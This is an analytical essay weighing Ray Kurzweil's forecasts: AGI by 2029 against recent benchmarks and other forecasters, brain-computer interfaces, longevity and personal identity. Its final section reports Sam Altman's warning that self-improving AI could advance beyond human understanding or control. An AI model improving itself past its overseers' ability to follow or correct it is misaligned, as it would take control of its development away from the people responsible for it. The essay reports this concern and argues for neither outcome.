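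Kurzweil's prediction of general agreement is odd, because he often points out how people withhold it. Playing chess well once seemed to require creative abilities that no computer could have. When a computer beat everyone, people decided that chess wasn't so hard. If they treat other skills the same way, machines could meet his definition in 2029 while people still disagree about whether they have. It would be fairer to judge his forecast by what the machines can do.

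### What AI could do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better measures of expert work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

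Progress this fast suggests that a lot could change in three more years. But the best public model still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, and the standard was a competent freelancer rather than the leading expert in each field. The projects also covered only work that can be done on a computer.

Physical tasks are harder to judge. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* This is impressive for models that weren't designed to control robots, but a simulation leaves out a lot that goes wrong in a real kitchen, and few people would want a household robot that failed four times in ten. Whether this counts against Kurzweil depends on whether "every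 field" includes plumbing and nursing, which his stated definition doesn't exclude.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence of faster progress and found it less decisive than it looked. Models still struggle with messy real-world work. Some of the best attempts to measure this problem are rather strange, such as a café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. It matters especially for Kurzweil's forecast, because a machine that matched experts only at well-defined problems would not meet his definition of AGI.

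### Other people's dates

Several forecasters now expect AGI sooner than Kurzweil does. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved closer to Kurzweil's date during 2026. After a Google conference earlier in the year, he told Axios that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 but saw 2029 as possible (quoted by Parekh in *AI*). By October, he expected it within two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal.

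Larger groups give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, before most of the progress described above.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
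| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | An agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can | Provisionally, 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Kurzweil | AI that matches experts in every field at once | By 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
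| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |

Legg's forecast does not show that 2029 is too late, because his milestone is matching typical people, which is much easier than matching experts, as Kurzweil's requires. Hassabis sets a high bar and still arrives at about the same date as Kurzweil. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The AI Futures Project makes the strongest case that 2029 is late, since its definition is close to Kurzweil's and it gives roughly even odds of getting there before 2028. But it revised its forecast recently. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

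Different definitions can't account for the gap of about twenty years between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects, because it leaves out physical jobs and requires AI to beat only the 90th percentile. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, and would be later without that assumption. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered about six months before the AI Futures Project's update. That update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The panel's answers are out of date if that estimate is right, but they could be closer to the truth if it is wrong or if faster research doesn't help with messy work.

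The word "every" may explain more. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the panel's milestone by years, whereas "virtually all tasks" leaves room for exceptions. Kurzweil's definition also says "every", and he has already allowed that AI might not match the best poets until 2032. His 2029 forecast is still bold if his definition is read literally, but on a loose reading it is now ordinary among people who work closely with AI, and some of them would call it cautious.

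Sayash Kapoor, who criticized Kurzweil's chart in 2024, doubts that the arrival date matters as much as all this suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, a hospital that could use an expert machine in 2029 would still have to retrain its staff and decide who is liable for the machine's mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones where it can't. If that gap persists, AI could be far beyond the best people in some fields by 2029 and still behind them in others, which would give both Kurzweil and his critics evidence that they had been right.

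## Could brains be connected to the cloud in time for 2045?

The singularity as Kurzweil defines it requires people to extend their own minds with AI, in addition to machines that match human experts. That would take a kind of connection between brains and computers that nobody has built. As of late 2026, the best brain implants let paralysed people operate a computer, but they don't make anyone better at thinking. Such a connection could be built by 2045, but probably only if AI far more capable than people does much of the engineering.

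### What the link would have to do

Kurzweil wants to enlarge the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that people use for language and abstract thought. In the 2024 book he expects to connect its "upper ranges" to virtual neurons in the cloud during the 2030s. By then, he writes, the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

Tiny robots would make the connection, travelling to the brain through the capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. Kurzweil called them "robots the size of molecules" in a 2024 interview with the Guardian, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*. He had described devices the size of blood cells, also for the 2030s, in a 2013 interview with Fortune. A red blood cell is more than a thousand times as wide as a typical protein molecule. A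 blood-cell-sized robot might have room for electronics, but the walls of the brain's capillaries keep out nearly everything that large, so it would have to communicate with neurons from inside the vessel. A molecule-sized robot might get through the wall, but nobody knows how to fit a transmitter and a power supply into one.

After reaching the neurons, the robots would have to detect signals across much of the neocortex and make chosen neurons fire in patterns that mean something to the person. All that data would have to pass in and out through the skull. The robots would also have to work for decades without causing clots or inflammation. Their users would be healthy people, who have less reason than paralysed patients to accept the risk.

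Levy told Kurzweil in the Wired interview that the connection was still "a little fuzzy". Kurzweil answered with his forecast for the 2030s. He has always been more definite about the date than about the engineering. Researchers who share the idea have been less definite about the date. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a proposal, with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas as senior author, for robots that would monitor and control signals to and from brain cells. The article credits Kurzweil with the concept but dates the interface only to "this century", which could mean as late as 2100.

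### What implants can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reports that the implant lets him move a cursor with his mind. Neuralink has since worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it said US regulators had let it start a pivotal trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

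Other companies avoid pushing wires into the brain. Synchron passes its device through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which controls movement. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface. The Rundown's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense’s push for a brain interface* reports both companies' results.

| Company | Where the electrodes sit | Number of electrodes | Progress by late 2026 |
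|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 participants; pivotal trial approved |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel | 16 | Consistent signals over 12 months in six participants |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | US clearance for use for up to 30 days |

Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh could select targets on a screen at 8 bits per second. Picking one square out of about a thousand takes ten bits, so he was making a little under one correct click a second. Linguists who compared 17 languages in 2019 estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second, roughly five times his rate. Systems that decode attempted speech are faster than cursors. A Stanford group reached 62 words a minute with one in 2023, about 40% of the pace of ordinary conversation.

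These speeds can change the life of someone who cannot move or speak. For everyone else, the implant would be slower than using their hands or voice. Even a perfect version would only let people express their thoughts faster, and they would still think with the same brain.

To add capacity, a link would need far more connections. Kurzweil told Fortune in 2013 that the neocortex has about 300 million "pattern recognizers", which he regards as its basic units. Neuralink's implant has roughly one electrode for every 300,000 of them. For each to have its own electrode by 2045, the number of electrodes would have to double about once a year. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years. That growth is exponential, but at that pace it would take more than a century to reach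 every pattern recognizer, though Kurzweil may not need a connection to each one.

Kurzweil also made a forecast that people can check much sooner. In the 2024 book, he writes that simple BCIs will "impact daily life much like smartphones do today" during the coming decade. More than two years later, the leading company has a few dozen users, all in studies.

### Sending thoughts in

Kurzweil's link also has to send information into the brain, which is harder than reading information out. Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, compares the brain to an office building. When people in one office ask another office for something, the reply makes sense because both sides know who asked and why. Electrical stimulation is more like putting a charge on the wires in the walls, which makes the lights flicker in every office without anyone knowing what the message means.

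Experiments with touch and sight show the problem. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles sensation in the hand, one electrode may produce a buzz, the next a tapping and another a feeling of cold. Researchers have to ask the person which it was. In the visual part of the brain, stimulation produces spots of light that don't combine into a picture. Researchers can't yet make a person see a face this way, so they are a long way from putting an idea into someone's brain.

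The brain may be able to learn to use signals from the cloud. Many people with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from the crude signals the implants send to the hearing nerve. But that nerve already carries sound, and no nerve carries abstract thoughts from outside.

Engineers are working on alternatives to wires. Nurmikko's *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (2026) reviews silicon chips the size of a grain of sand, each of which could sense or stimulate nearby neurons. The chips need power sent through the skin and skull. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a stranger idea, in which surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the brain and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the new cells, and light would send signals to them. This could avoid the damage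 threads do by displacing tissue, but a patent doesn't show that the idea works. Two of the inventors left to found another company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old.

### Kurzweil's own company of choice

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old start-up that has raised $27 million and wants to build a BCI that doesn't require surgery. Users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap containing magnetic coils. The company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap and is still experimenting on mice, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

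Subsense plans to use two types of particle with a headset. One type would scatter near-infrared light differently when the electric field around it changed, so that the headset could read nearby neurons. The other would stimulate neurons by turning a magnetic field from the headset into a small electrical effect. The company hopes to start pilot studies in people in 2027–29 and to have a consumer device from 2031. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, gives Parkinson's disease as the company's initial target.

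These particles are much simpler than the robots in Kurzweil's book, since they carry no computer and depend on the headset for everything, but getting enough of them to the right place may still be difficult. *Researchers Map How Nanoparticles And Predictive Models Could Improve Brain Drug Delivery* (Dam, 2026) lists obstacles facing researchers who are trying to carry drugs into the brain with nanoparticles, including low accumulation in the brain, uncertain long-term safety and differences between animals and people. Users of a BCI will also have to keep inhaling the particles if they leave the brain, and the system may have to relearn their positions each time. Particles that stay in the brain will have to be safe for decades.

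Kurzweil now has an interest in the company's success, so his calling its approach "particularly compelling" is not independent evidence that it will work. But he has had hopes for such technology since at least 2003, when Subsense (2026) quotes him as calling nanobots a significant improvement on surgical implants. The company's chief executive is more guarded and says some of Kurzweil's ideas "still belong to the future".

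### Could AI build the link?

Neuralink took ten years from its founding to win approval for a pivotal trial of a device that moves a cursor. At that pace, companies have time for about two more generations of implants before 2045. Kurzweil's best answer is that the pace will change, because he expects people to engineer the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". If he is right about 2029, engineers would have about fifteen years to use such AI.

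Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also named nanobots among the things that future models might design, in a podcast released on 6 December 2026 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). But a device designed by AI would still need a safety trial. If regulators want ten years of evidence before healthy people put robots in their brains, a working device has to be ready and the trial has to begin by 2035. AI might shorten the trial by predicting harm accurately from simulations, though regulators would need a reason to trust the predictions.

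### Will Kurzweil live to see it?

Kurzweil told the Guardian that he takes about 80 pills a day to stay healthy until longevity escape velocity, when medical progress will add a year to life expectancy for each year that passes. If that fails, he plans to have his body frozen.

His date for escape velocity has varied. In March 2024 he told an audience at South by Southwest that by 2029 "diligent" people would get back a full year for each year that passed, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The book that June said 2030, and in the Guardian interview he said the early 2030s. By his Barcelona speech in March 2025 the date was around 2032, and it was still 2032 in July 2026, according to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026). The 2032 date fits what he told the Guardian in 2024, so he may have become more precise without changing his mind, and the 2029 date may always have been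 for people who look after themselves unusually well. If he did delay the date by three years in a single year, escape velocity was further away at the end of that year than at the start.

An older forecast is more damaging. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty, but no technology could do that by then.

Researchers who study ageing are mostly unconvinced. Some are testing ways to reprogramme damaged cells and others are developing drugs against the mechanisms of ageing, but Gefen notes that most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early studies of people. Much of it targets particular diseases. Escape velocity would require gains in life expectancy to speed up enormously, but S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, reported with colleagues in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived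 countries had slowed since 1990.

Kurzweil expects AI to do this by testing drugs in simulation. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* replies that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", because food takes time to grow however fast farmers exchange information, and drugs likewise must be tested in living bodies. This objection seems right for the early 2030s. A treatment that slowed ageing might exist by 2032, but doctors would need years of results to know how much life it added. This doesn't affect whether younger people could merge with AI in 2045, but it gives Kurzweil a personal reason to hope for early dates.

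### Would the merged person still be you?

Kurzweil expects people to be able to upload their entire brains by the early 2040s, according to Business Standard's review of the book. He also wants to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from 50 boxes of letters and other belongings, DNA, and the memories of people who knew him. He grants that one can argue the result would not be his father. But he argues, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, that it would be more like the man he remembers than his father would be if he were still alive. However, a copy can resemble someone perfectly without being that person. For example, a living woman who was copied would not expect to wake up as the copy.

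Kurzweil has a better argument for merging. Suppose surgeons replaced one of your neurons with an artificial one that did exactly the same job. You would surely still be you. If they replaced the rest one at a time, no single replacement would turn you into someone else, and eventually your whole brain would be artificial. The body already replaces much of its material in a similar way. Kurzweil concludes that a person is a continuing pattern, whatever it is made of.

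The philosopher Susan Schneider worries about enhancement as well as replacement. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes, in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). People could unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves. The argument from gradual replacement doesn't answer her objection, because it depends on the pattern staying the same, and the singularity would make the pattern a million times bigger. Enhancing people in small steps doesn't solve this, since small changes can add up to a large one.

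Kurzweil could reply that children grow into adults with much greater abilities and remain the same people. But an adult still thinks with the brain the child had. If the artificial part of a mind were a million times more capable than the biological part, the original person might contribute almost nothing to its thoughts. No experiment could easily settle whether the original person had survived, since the enhanced person would have the old memories and would sincerely claim to be the same person. If Schneider is right, the technology could arrive on time and still not fulfill Kurzweil's promise that people can become more intelligent without losing themselves.

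### A singularity without the merger

Many people now use "singularity" to mean something that doesn't require a brain link. On the December podcast, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders explains the term as a point where AI advances so fast that people can no longer understand or control it. AI would get there by repeatedly improving itself. Altman was not confident that this would go well if developers just let it run, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far AI could improve itself.

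This meaning is older than Kurzweil's. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge meant the same process in 1993 when he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own designs, but he expects people to keep up by merging with them. Altman comes closer to Kurzweil on one point. He doubts the limits will have to last forever, because "people will get smarter".

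AI could therefore improve itself beyond human understanding well before 2045, while the best brain implants are still helping patients type. Some of the forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 would not be surprised if this happened by 2030. Kurzweil's definition of the singularity requires people to merge with AI, so by that definition it would not have happened, though many people would say it had come early and that he had been too cautious. Machines would have left people behind, which is the outcome he says merging will prevent.
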